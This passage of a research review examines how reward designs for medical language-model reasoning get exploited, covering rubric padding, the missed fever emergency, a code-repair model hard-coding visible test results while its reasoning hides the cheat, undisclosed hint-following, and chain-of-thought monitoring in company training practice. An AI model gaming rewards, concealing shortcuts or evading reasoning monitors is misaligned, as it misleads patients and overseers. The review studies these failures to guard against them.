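| 8B | 73.5 → 73.9 | 60.2 → 63.5 | 76.1 → 79.1 | 77.5 → 79.8 |

Every score improved. Faithfulness ended well above its level before training at 1.7B, but only one or two points above it at 4B and 8B. At 8B, much of the scorer's effect was to prevent the small loss seen with F1 alone, while at 4B, F1 alone had caused no loss. The evaluation also isn't fully independent, because the scorer had learned to imitate models much like the judges that later graded the results. The Qwen judge was one of the three models that labeled the scorer's training data, and another was a Gemma model.

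GRACE applies its process reward to the whole output, the kind of scoring that failed in FaithMed. Several differences could explain why it worked in GRACE. GRACE judges every step by the same standard, so the total doesn't mix criteria that only some steps affect. The reasoning is also short, typically four or five steps in the benchmark, and the model doesn't have to search. Step-level credit probably matters more as attempts get longer and their steps differ more.

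The share of faithful steps is an average, so a model can easily inflate it by adding steps that merely restate the passages. Using the lowest step score instead, as Yun and colleagues do to rank outputs, would remove this incentive, much as the per-claim minimum does in MedAgent-R1.

### Checking steps against clinical guidelines

Some medical procedures are explicit enough for a program to check each step without a language model. *Beyond Outcome Verification* describes rewards based on such checks for judging the risk of bias in medical studies, a task with published criteria and fixed decision rules. Rewarding steps that follow the rules gave an F1 score 6.5% higher than rewarding correct answers alone. A fixed rule is much harder to exploit with persuasive wording than an LLM judge, but few clinical decisions have such explicit rules.

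Treatment guidelines are harder to use because more than one route to a decision is often valid. Bhatt and Zitnik give the example of a blood test for heart damage in patients with chest pain, which British and Brazilian guidelines both support but through different sequences of questions. A reward based on one sequence would penalize a model for following the other. A model can also follow a guideline correctly and still give the wrong answer, because the guideline's last step may be a test or an eligibility rule when the question asks for something else.

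Their experiments show that training on a single reference path can reduce accuracy. Supervised training on answers alone gave a weighted accuracy of 78.0 and a guideline score of 53.1. Adding the reference paths raised the guideline score to 71.3 but cut accuracy to 64.0. Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the reference path then raised accuracy to only 68.2 and left the guideline score almost unchanged at 71.6.

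In their own method, GUIDER, the model being trained also proposes four possible paths for each case. If the answer is correct, the model earns extra reward for reasoning that resembles these paths. Accuracy rose to 82.5 and the guideline score to 73.5. The model also learns directly from the reference paths throughout training, which may account for some of the improvement.

GUIDER only partly solves the problem of multiple valid routes. It weights each proposed path by how much of the single reference path it covers, so a valid path that shares few steps with the reference still gets little reward. It also measures similarity by counting shared words, which Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge can miss equivalent steps that are worded differently. The reverse error, matching steps that differ in meaning, may be more dangerous. The comparison ignores words of one or two characters, including "no"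 and every whole number below 100, so a step that requires a kidney function reading above 30 would perfectly match one that requires a reading above 60.

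## Rewards for completeness

A check on each citation or step covers only what the model wrote, so it would not catch that MedAgent-R1's better summary of the diabetes case omitted the 14% fall in all major events. To penalize an omission, a reward needs a list of what the answer should contain.

### Recall, precision and padding

Chen and colleagues have such lists for the 800 questions they used to test grounding. Three physicians wrote the lists from a fixed set of retrieved documents and kept each claim that at least two of them endorsed.

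One question is which anticoagulant suits a 55-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and reduced kidney function. The list for this question has five claims. Three lead to the answer: her stroke risk calls for an anticoagulant, the newer oral drugs are better than warfarin, and apixaban is the safest of these for her kidneys. Another covers when apixaban needs a lower dose, and the last gives the dose of rivaroxaban, a drug she would not receive. An answer that explained apixaban perfectly but never mentioned rivaroxaban would be incomplete by this list.

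GPT-5.5 decides whether a model's claim conveys the same medical information as a listed one. It agreed with the physicians' majority on 92.5% of 200 claims. Recall is the share of listed claims that the model covers, precision is the share of the model's claims that match the list, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a list has six claims. If an answer makes five claims and four match, its recall is 0.67, its precision 0.80 and its F1 0.73. If another answer makes twelve claims and five match, its recall is higher, at 0.83, but its precision falls to 0.42 and its F1 to 0.56. A reward for recall alone would favor the twelve-claim answer, although seven of its claims are not on the list. Adding text cannot undo a match, so extra claims would never lower this reward, and the model would do best by writing everything it could think of.

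F1 discourages padding but still allows a fair amount. When each match covers a different listed claim, F1 equals twice the number of matches divided by the number of claims written plus the number listed. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of a new match is more than half the current F1. For the five-claim answer, that threshold is 36%, so adding a claim can raise the expected F1 even if the claim will probably miss.

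Chen and colleagues' version would have another loophole if it were used as a training reward. Every matching claim counts toward precision, so a model could raise its score by repeating a matched claim in different words. Their model couldn't have learned to do this because they used the score only for testing.

### HealthBench's weighted criteria

Recall gives every listed claim equal weight. A rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer, can give them different weights. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written criteria. A criterion has positive points if it describes something the answer should do and negative points if it describes something to avoid. The score is the net points earned divided by the total positive points available. For example, a conversation might offer 10, 6 and 4 points and have one penalty of 5. An answer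 that earns the 10 and the 4 but triggers the penalty scores (10 + 4 − 5) / 20, or 45%.

HealthBench scores responses on five dimensions, which *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) lists as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Most of the points still reward including particular content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify the criteria and found that 76.1% of the weight went to content that should be present and 22.5% to checks for errors or unwanted content.

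HealthBench also has consensus criteria, on which the physicians agreed strongly. According to *RubricsTree* (2026), these cover behaviors such as referring emergencies, responding well under uncertainty and avoiding unsafe advice.

It is hard to know how much a rubric should require. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met an average of only 10.2 criteria. This figure may be low because most of the participating physicians were residents and the researchers had removed cases that were easy for leading language models. Even so, a model rewarded for meeting all 30 criteria would learn to write far more than a physician does.

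Zheng and colleagues therefore give no credit for the first nine criteria an answer meets. The tenth and every later one each earn 1/21 of the full score. This stops an answer from scoring well by meeting only a few criteria, but ten minor criteria still count as much as ten that include the essential warning.

### Rejecting the alternatives

A complete diagnosis also covers the conditions it rules out. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a 45-year-old man has chest tightness that gets worse when he breathes deeply. A good answer would name a blood clot in the lung and a collapsed lung as dangerous possibilities and explain what would count for or against each.

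A rubric can ask for both the name and the explanation, but a judge may give credit for the name alone. Mahmoud and colleagues studied criteria that a judge credited during training but three stronger models all rejected. In 32.9% of these cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a multi-part requirement. In another 21.1%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific point required.

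Judges can also overcount. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the cold-started CRPO model averaged 3.24 rejected options on MedMCQA. Each question there has only three wrong options, so the judge must have counted some rejections more than once.

Gu and colleagues measure comprehensiveness by counting four behaviors, including backtracking and verification. They took these behaviors from research on what makes GRPO training effective, not from what clinicians expect in an explanation. A model that gets a case right the first time doesn't need to backtrack, so more backtracking can mean more mistakes. On MedXpertQA, all four behaviors were more common under CRPO than under GRPO, yet the CRPO model rejected fewer wrong options. These counts measure how a model works through a problem and are poor evidence of what it covers.

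### Training on rubric scores

Several projects use HealthBench's criteria for training as well as testing. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained judges its own answers, and the reward is the points earned divided by the positive points available. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of HealthBench's conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) reserves HealthBench's hardest conversations for testing. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rewards based on criteria selected for each conversation led to higher HealthBench scores than rewards based on fixed or automatically generated criteria.

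A higher score on the kind of criteria used in training does not show that a model's answers are better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts with automatically generated criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly accurate judge, scored the answers during training. Three stronger commercial models then compared answers from before and after training. When they used the criteria, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings without the criteria, on a scale from 1 to 7.

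| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The reward made the answers more complete, but they got worse in every other way. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Criteria for including something made up 90.2% of the rubric weight, and the share of these that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria that check for errors or unwanted content, the share met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

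The same model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 31.6 out of 100, so HealthBench alone would have shown only an improvement.

The judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may have exaggerated the decline. But all three judges rated factual correctness lower on its own scale. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting and do not claim to have shown that the inclusion criteria caused the decline.

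### The missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B. The researchers measured coverage with HealthBench's case-specific criteria. They used the consensus criteria, which they had kept out of training, to score what they call appropriateness. An appropriate answer makes the right decision for the patient, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

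After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case. One requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text. Its accuracy on MedQA also fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, although an 8B model trained the same way lost only 0.2 points.

The researchers attribute the damage to adding up points for separate criteria, which lets a model miss the emergency and make up the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. They tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the size of the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning.

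ProRubric groups the criteria into two to five phases of care. In an emergency, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a phase's points only if it meets all of that phase's criteria. If there were ten equally weighted criteria, four of them in the last phase, an answer that missed only the referral in that phase would lose a tenth of the points in an ordinary sum but four tenths under ProRubric. Each phase also has a failure clause, which removes all of the phase's points for a fault such as delaying urgent care.

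The table compares versions of the 4B model.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing how the criteria combine improved both scores, and asking a judge for one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. But ProRubric recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness. The rest of the loss may come from faults that no criterion covers, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues explain the decline in their own model. ProRubric still adds up points across phases, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

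Supervised training on ready-made answers from the same collection did better in some respects. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and scored 35.1 on HealthBench, compared with 34.7 for ProRubric. But MedQA accuracy fell to 59.5%, while ProRubric's was almost unchanged at 65.1%. For open-ended advice, good examples may therefore be a better way to teach coverage than a rubric reward, though with some loss of exam accuracy.

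### Controlling for length

In the "shorter answers" version, the researchers halved the maximum response length. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely improved, so they conclude that length is not the cause of the problem. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if answers stayed at their original length.

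They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Appropriateness recovered only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

Length can also be part of the score. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on clinicians' conversations, introduced a length adjustment that *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also applies to HealthBench's hard subset:

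adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

Here, s is the original score from 0 to 1 and ℓ is the answer's length in characters. For the hard subset, c is 0.0000784, so every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 7.84 points out of 100. On HealthBench Professional, the reduction is 2.94 points.

The length adjustment can change which model scores higher. On the hard subset, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and scored 25.25 after the adjustment, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 1,700 characters and scored 41.21. Reversing the adjustment gives about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B's developers say they did not explicitly limit length in post-training.

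A training reward could include the same deduction. It would discourage padding, but a fixed deduction per character would also penalize a long answer to a patient who has several problems. It would penalize a necessary warning as much as a needless reminder of the same length.

### Whether grounding is enough

MedAgent-R1 indirectly tests whether completeness needs its own reward. Chen and colleagues rewarded grounding, correct answers and efficient searching, but not coverage. The table gives F1 against the physicians' lists and the comprehensiveness score on HealthBench conversations, both out of 100.

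| Training | F1 against physicians' lists | HealthBench comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Outcome-only reward | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| Full reward | 82.6 | 68.8 |

By the physicians' lists, the grounding reward made the summaries far more complete. By the HealthBench score, it made almost no difference.

Part of the explanation may be that F1 also measures precision. The physicians could list only claims that followed from their set of documents. If a model stops adding claims from memory and writes what it finds in similar documents, a larger share of its claims will match the lists, even if it covers no more of the listed claims. Chen and colleagues do not report precision and recall separately, but an F1 of 82.6 requires a recall of roughly 70% or more. If the outcome-only model already had a recall of 78% and a precision of 47%, its F1 would be about 58.7,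 and raising precision alone to about 88% would account for the whole gain.

Recall probably rose too. In the diabetes case, the full model's two extra searches found the trial result and the kidney guidance, the kind of supporting points the physicians were asked to list. So a grounding reward can improve coverage indirectly by making the model search for evidence it would otherwise have skipped.

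The two scores also apply to different texts. The physicians' lists apply to the evidence summary, the part the grounding reward checks, while HealthBench applies to the advice the patient reads. A better summary does not necessarily lead to fuller advice.

The HealthBench comprehensiveness score may not be a good measure of coverage, either. Chen and colleagues did not use the official scoring. They say that GPT-5.5 scored the conversations with their own rubric for correctness, relevance, factual support, consistency and overclaiming, so it is unclear how they obtained a comprehensiveness score. Outcome-only training raised that score by 9.2 points, about as much as it raised HealthBench accuracy (9.5 points), while F1 fell. A broad answer may score well whether or not its claims come from the evidence.

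The results suggest that a grounding reward can improve coverage of the available evidence, but not that it can replace a reward for completeness. It still does not penalize omissions, as the missing 14% shows. Chen and colleagues did not train a version with an added coverage reward, which would have been a more direct test.

### Covering more without inventing support

An answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with fifteen has a 54% chance. Mahmoud and colleagues found that both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect ones rose during training. A coverage reward can make this worse by leading a model to address points on which it has no evidence.

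One remedy is to limit the list to what the evidence can support, as Chen and colleagues did. A model that finds the right documents can then cover the whole list without making anything up. On those lists, coverage and grounding improved together at first. Raising the weight on faithfulness from 0.1 to 0.5 increased F1 from 65.3 to 82.6, and accuracy rose slightly. Doubling the weight to 1.0, the setting that led to hedging, raised F1 only to 86.2. But a list drawn from a fixed set of documents omits anything missing from them, even if a competent physician would insist on it.

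A reward could also count a listed claim as covered only if the sentence stating it cites a source that supports it. Chen and colleagues already measure matching and support separately. Padding an answer with unsupported sentences would then not raise the reward, but padding it with well-supported sentences that the patient doesn't need still could.

Neither remedy helps when the evidence is missing. A complete answer should mention the gap, and MedAgent-R1 prompts the model to state when evidence is insufficient. But no search result is likely to support a sentence such as "no trial has tested this drug in patients like her." If the training program treats that sentence as a claim, the whole summary fails the faithfulness check, and the model would get a higher reward for leaving the gap out.

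## Training the stated reasoning to be the reasoning that produced the answer

An explanation can cite a source for every claim and cover everything a physician would ask for without having influenced the answer. In the diabetes case, the full version of MedAgent-R1 recommended metformin with empagliflozin and cited a search result for each claim. It may have derived this recommendation from the guideline and the trial report, or it may have recalled the drugs first and then searched for documents that supported them. Both processes could produce the same evidence summary and so earn the same reward.

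The prescribing information in that case has a kidney function cutoff of 30. If the next patient's reading were 25, a model that works from its sources should reconsider empagliflozin, but a model that had already settled on the drug could still recommend it, citing a source for every claim and leaving out the cutoff. Claim-level entailment checks would not catch this, because they measure grounding. Causal faithfulness needs different tests and training methods, which researchers have developed mainly on mathematics and programming.

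### Testing whether the reasoning mattered

One way to test this is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, gave two open models hinted versions of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept the questions where the hint changed the answer. Four commercial models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B but 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. In the remaining cases, a reader could not tell from the reasoning what had decided the answer.

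Another test alters the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains a hinted answer of 40 and the model repeats it in its reasoning. Researchers can change 40 to −40 in the reasoning alone or in the prompt alone, and measure how far each change shifts the probabilities of the possible answers. Jia and colleagues combine the two shifts:

score = (shift from altering the reasoning − shift from altering the prompt) / (sum of both shifts)

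A score near +1 means the answer follows the reasoning, and a score near −1 means it follows the prompt directly. An answer that doesn't change is harder to interpret, because a model may recognize the altered figure as a mistake and correct it.

It is also possible to look for the earliest point at which the model already gives its answer. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, cut the reasoning off after each step and instruct the model to answer immediately. In one school mathematics problem, a character wants to throw a javelin at a dragon from as far outside its reach as possible. Stopped after the first step, the model answers 1,200 feet, which is the range of the throw. Stopped after the second, it has subtracted the dragon's reach of 1,000 feet and correctly answers 200. Parekh and Goyal call this the commitment point and classify every later step as "performative". If the reasoning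 has T steps and the first correct answer comes after step c, then:

performative share = (T − c) / (T − 1)

With ten steps and a commitment point at step four, the share is 6/9, or 0.67.

This definition has a serious gap because it compares the early answers with the answer key, not with the model's own final answer. A model that settles on a wrong diagnosis in its first line and defends it for a page has no commitment point, and Parekh and Goyal set its performative share to zero. Yu and colleagues' version of the test, which tracks the probability of the model's own answer, can detect this rationalization. On a multiple-choice exam, a lucky guess can also place the commitment point too early.

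Parekh and Goyal say they measure "temporal" faithfulness, meaning whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. They do not claim that the steps before that point caused the answer.

### Restricting the direct route from question to answer

Jia and colleagues describe causal faithfulness as a matter of how information reaches the answer. When a language model writes its answer, a mechanism called attention lets it draw on every earlier token, including the prompt. Information can therefore reach the answer through the written reasoning or bypass it. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, they set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

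- Sufficiency: the reasoning largely determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: given the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This concerns disclosure, not coverage of what an expert would require.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

They measure sufficiency by how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading the reasoning. For the other two conditions, they first tried blocking attention. If blocking the answer's access to the prompt changes the answer probabilities a lot, information was bypassing the reasoning. If blocking its access to the reasoning changes those probabilities a lot, the answer needed the reasoning.

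Their preferred measures use gradients instead. For each token t, they calculate gₜ, which is how strongly a small change in the token's internal representation would affect the model's error on the answer:

prompt share = sum of gₜ over the prompt / sum of gₜ over all tokens

reasoning share = sum of gₜ over the reasoning / sum of gₜ over all tokens

A faithful model should have a low prompt share and a high reasoning share. Both shares are sums, so longer reasoning could raise the reasoning share simply by adding tokens.

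Jia and colleagues checked the measures against the GPQA results. The uncertainty and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, while the necessity measure based on blocked attention ranked them in reverse. The differences were statistically significant across questions, but the comparison involved only two models, so an uninformative measure would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

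They then changed how GRPO updates the model. The sampled outputs, rewards and advantages stay the same, and the reward still depends only on the task result. There are four versions:

- The update mask prevents answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the algorithm computes the update.
- The gradient mask lets answer tokens attend to the prompt as usual, but prevents the update from strengthening that connection.
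- CoT Gradient (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning written before an answer) lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. To get more answers right, the model has to improve how it writes and uses its reasoning.
- FACT finds the small change to the prompt's internal representation that would most increase the training error, and then trains the model with that change in place. This makes details taken straight from the prompt less dependable.

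The two masks need much more memory because they are incompatible with the standard fast implementation of attention. Jia and colleagues could not use either one when they trained a 7B model on long mathematical reasoning.

### Hinted arithmetic and code repair

In the arithmetic experiment, Gemma3-1B solved multiplication and division problems that came with a guess from a "Stanford professor". The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model that always copied it would score about 75% without calculating anything. Most versions of training, including ordinary GRPO, ended near that level. Under ordinary GRPO, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, while its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number.

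All four changes made the hinted number appear in the reasoning much more often. This is an imperfect measure of disclosure, because when the hint is correct, a model that calculates the answer itself will also write that number. The alteration test is more convincing. Its score became increasingly negative during ordinary training, meaning that the answer depended more on the hint in the prompt than on the hint in the reasoning. The score stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks, while FACT helped less consistently. CoT Gradient also gave substantially higher accuracy than the other methods when the hint was wrong, so it seems to have reduced the model's reliance on the hint as well as revealing it.

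In the code-repair experiment, Gemma3-4B had to fix a faulty program and earned its reward by passing tests it could see. It could cheat by writing the expected results of those tests into the program, and every version of training led it to do so. Nearly all the programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed the hidden ones.

After ordinary GRPO, the reasoning almost never revealed the cheating, and the gradient mask did no better. The update mask, FACT and CoT Gradient all made the cheating visible much more often, and CoT Gradient was the most consistent. The pattern was the same in a 12B model.

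However, the main measure counts a shortcut as "visible" if the hard-coded table merely appears in the reasoning section. In the example that Jia and colleagues print, the reasoning describes the program containing the table as a "corrected version", so a programmer would spot the problem only by reading the code. Still, the methods ranked the same when a separate LLM judge checked whether the reasoning explicitly revealed the shortcut.

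The last experiment is closest to the medical problem because the shortcut appears only after training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. The models trained with CoT Gradient and ordinary GRPO were equally accurate on problems without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. Among answers that followed a hint, disclosure became less common during ordinary training. With CoT Gradient, the share whose reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly reached about 90%.

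So the method can make reasoning more revealing without reducing accuracy, but it does not reliably make the model resist a bad influence. If a referral letter suggests the wrong diagnosis and the model adopts it, a clinician who sees the letter mentioned in the reasoning could question its influence. It is unknown whether the method would work on influences this subtle, because Jia and colleagues tested only obvious hints and hard-coded results. They also describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

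### Withholding reward from reasoning written after the answer

Parekh and Goyal's method, ProFIL, changes the reward instead of the update. They first find the commitment point in outputs the model produced before reinforcement learning. They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognize the steps after that point. On outputs the probe had not seen, it scored between 0.924 and 0.991 at distinguishing these steps from earlier ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

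During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes an output, and a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text. The probe reads the frozen copy's activations and estimates the probability that each step is performative. If the average probability reaches a threshold τ, the algorithm sets both the reward and the advantage to zero. The model being trained can't change the probe or the frozen copy, though it can still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies.

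Suppose four outputs have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the probe flags the first. The rewards become 0, 1, 0 and 0. The second output's advantage rises from +1 to about +1.73, and the two wrong outputs get −0.58 each. The flagged output gets an advantage of zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. If the probe also flagged a wrong output, that output would get zero instead of −0.58.

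Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with ordinary GRPO on four tasks, using 7B and 8B models. Each cell shows the GRPO result, then the ProFIL result.

| Task | Flagged as performative (%) | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6 → 0.0 | 77.8 → 83.0 | 2,351 → 1,895 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7 → 7.6 | 21.4 → 18.3 | 12,382 → 11,875 |
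| ToolUse (choosing software tools) | 52.7 → 46.8 | 52.9 → 55.9 | 1,248 → 1,018 |
| MMLU-Redux (questions in 57 subjects) | 1.6 → 0.8 | 62.4 → 62.4 | 4,973 → 5,240 |

The first column is the share of outputs flagged, except for ToolUse, where it is the average share of planning blocks flagged within an output.

Parekh and Goyal summarize this as reductions of 11% to 100%, but only the LiveCodeBench result is clear. The 100% reduction on GSM8K is a fall from three flagged outputs in 500 to none, and the 50% reduction on MMLU-Redux is a fall from eight to four. On ToolUse, the margins of error overlap. The rise in GSM8K accuracy is hard to attribute to the filter because so few of GRPO's final outputs were performative. With only one training run per condition, the rise may be due to chance.

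LiveCodeBench is also where the final ProFIL model was less accurate than the GRPO model. It solved 18.3% of the problems and the GRPO model solved 21.4%, a difference of about four problems out of 131. Parekh and Goyal's main results instead give the highest accuracy reached during training, when the model sampled its answers, which was 37% for ProFIL and 30% for GRPO. They acknowledge that the conclusion about accuracy depends on the measure.

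The definition of performative reasoning may contribute to the problem. Only outputs that reach a correct answer can have a commitment point, so the probe may learn to flag correct outputs. In the GRPO model, about 33% of LiveCodeBench outputs in the top third of probe scores were correct, compared with about 9% in the bottom third. Parekh and Goyal interpret this as a show of confidence by a model that already has the solution. Whatever the cause, the filter removes reward mostly from successful attempts, which is harmful on a task where successes are rare.

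Simply rewarding shorter reasoning did not have the same effect. A length penalty produced the shortest LiveCodeBench reasoning, at 11,349 characters, but raised the share of flagged outputs to 37.4%.

The probe supplies both the training signal and the main results, so the most useful evidence comes from other judges. GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, rated 49% of the GRPO model's LiveCodeBench outputs as faithful and 73% of ProFIL's. Another judge compared pairs of outputs and rated GRPO's as more padded in 71% of pairs on GSM8K but only 57% on LiveCodeBench, where the probe had recorded the clearest improvement. Parekh and Goyal also repeated the early-answer test on outputs from the trained models. The probe still separated performative outputs from faithful ones perfectly, so the model does not seem to have learned to evade it, at least on LiveCodeBench.

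Even a perfect filter of this kind would not make the remaining reasoning causally faithful. A model that can name the diagnosis before it writes anything could pass by writing one step and stopping. The filter could also conflict with completeness. A physician wants to know which dangerous alternatives the model ruled out, but those steps would count as performative if the model could already name the diagnosis when it wrote them.

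### The objection to scoring the reasoning

The main objection to ProFIL, and to any reward based on the reasoning, is that it may make the reasoning look right without making it more faithful. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that reinforcement learning can sometimes hide a behavior from the scorer meant to detect it. If that happened in a medical model, the reasoning would become more reassuring but less informative, and auditors would lose one of the few ways to see why the model makes mistakes. Pan and colleagues attribute both "faithfulness bias" and length bias to the tension between maximizing an imperfect score and reasoning well.

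The objection is weaker for an entailment check, because a model that passes by writing a supported claim has given the reader something useful, even if the claim had no part in producing the answer. It is stronger for a reward such as FaithMed's self-check criterion, which a model can meet by inventing a false start.

Leaving the reasoning unscored does not guarantee honesty either. In Jia and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model became less likely to disclose the hints it followed after ordinary GRPO training, which scored only the answers. Their own methods avoid part of the objection because they add no scorer for the model to satisfy. Jia and colleagues say developers could combine these methods with rewards for the reasoning, but did not test this.

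### What AI companies do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models, but not for deploying them. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). The purpose is to keep models from learning to evade monitors that read their reasoning for signs of unsafe behavior.

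AI companies have sometimes accidentally let graders read a model's reasoning during training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that this happened in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that it had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes earlier incidents involving Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

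Evidence is mixed on how much control models have over their reasoning. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to keep the word "chromosome" out of it while answering a genetics question. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most models below 10%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In that study, reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced this control more than tenfold. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control.

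The November study also found that better pre-trained models can do more without writing out their reasoning. This matters for causal faithfulness, because a model that can answer without its reasoning has less need to rely on it, as Yu and colleagues' experiments also suggest. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers have already said that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September, reasons less in visible text. During training and before deployment, OpenAI now evaluates how well monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

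### Scoring the explanation and not the private reasoning

One reply to the objection is that a reward can score the explanation shown to the user without scoring the model's private reasoning. The clinician would get an explanation trained to be grounded and complete, and auditors could still examine the unscored reasoning.

Among the medical methods that check evidence, MedAgent-R1 comes closest to leaving the model's private reasoning unscored. Its faithfulness reward applies only to the evidence summary and its relevance reward only to the searches, so nothing else the model writes before its answer is scored. Rubric rewards for health advice also score the reply that a patient would read. But FaithMed's judge reads the reasoning at every step, and GUIDER rewards reasoning that resembles a guideline path. CRPO scores the layout of the reasoning section but not its claims, which puts less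 pressure on the model to disguise its content. However, the clinician reads this same reasoning as the explanation, so CRPO has no separate private reasoning to leave unscored.

If no reward depends on whether the explanation matches the private reasoning, the model can reach its answer in one way and give the clinician a well-cited account of another. A clinician who sees only the explanation can't detect the mismatch, so someone with access to both would have to compare them outside training.

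The separation is also incomplete, because under GRPO a high score for the evidence summary reinforces the private reasoning that came before it. If good summaries tend to follow reasoning that resembles them, training could still make the private reasoning more presentable. A developer could reduce this effect by applying the summary's score only to the summary's tokens, much as FaithMed applies each step's score to that step.

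## Combining the rewards: sums, gates, filters and separate scaling

Most of the methods described so far produce several scores for each output, but GRPO needs a single advantage. The rule that combines the scores determines which errors training reinforces. A model will sometimes give a correct answer with an invented claim and sometimes a wrong answer with good support for every claim, and small changes to the rule can reverse which becomes more likely.

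### One group under four rules

Suppose a model writes four outputs to a clinical question, covering every combination of correct or wrong and grounded or fabricated. MedAgent-R1's reward gives 1 for accuracy and adds relevance (weight 0.2), faithfulness (0.5) and a search penalty (0.1). Its gate removes the accuracy credit if any claim fails the entailment check. Assume that the grounded outputs ran three of the eight allowed searches and have an average entailment score of 0.85, that the fabricated ones ran one search, and that every search was relevant. The rewards are:

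Correct, grounded: 1 + 0.2 + 0.425 − 0.0375 = 1.5875

Correct, fabricated: 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.0125 = −0.0625

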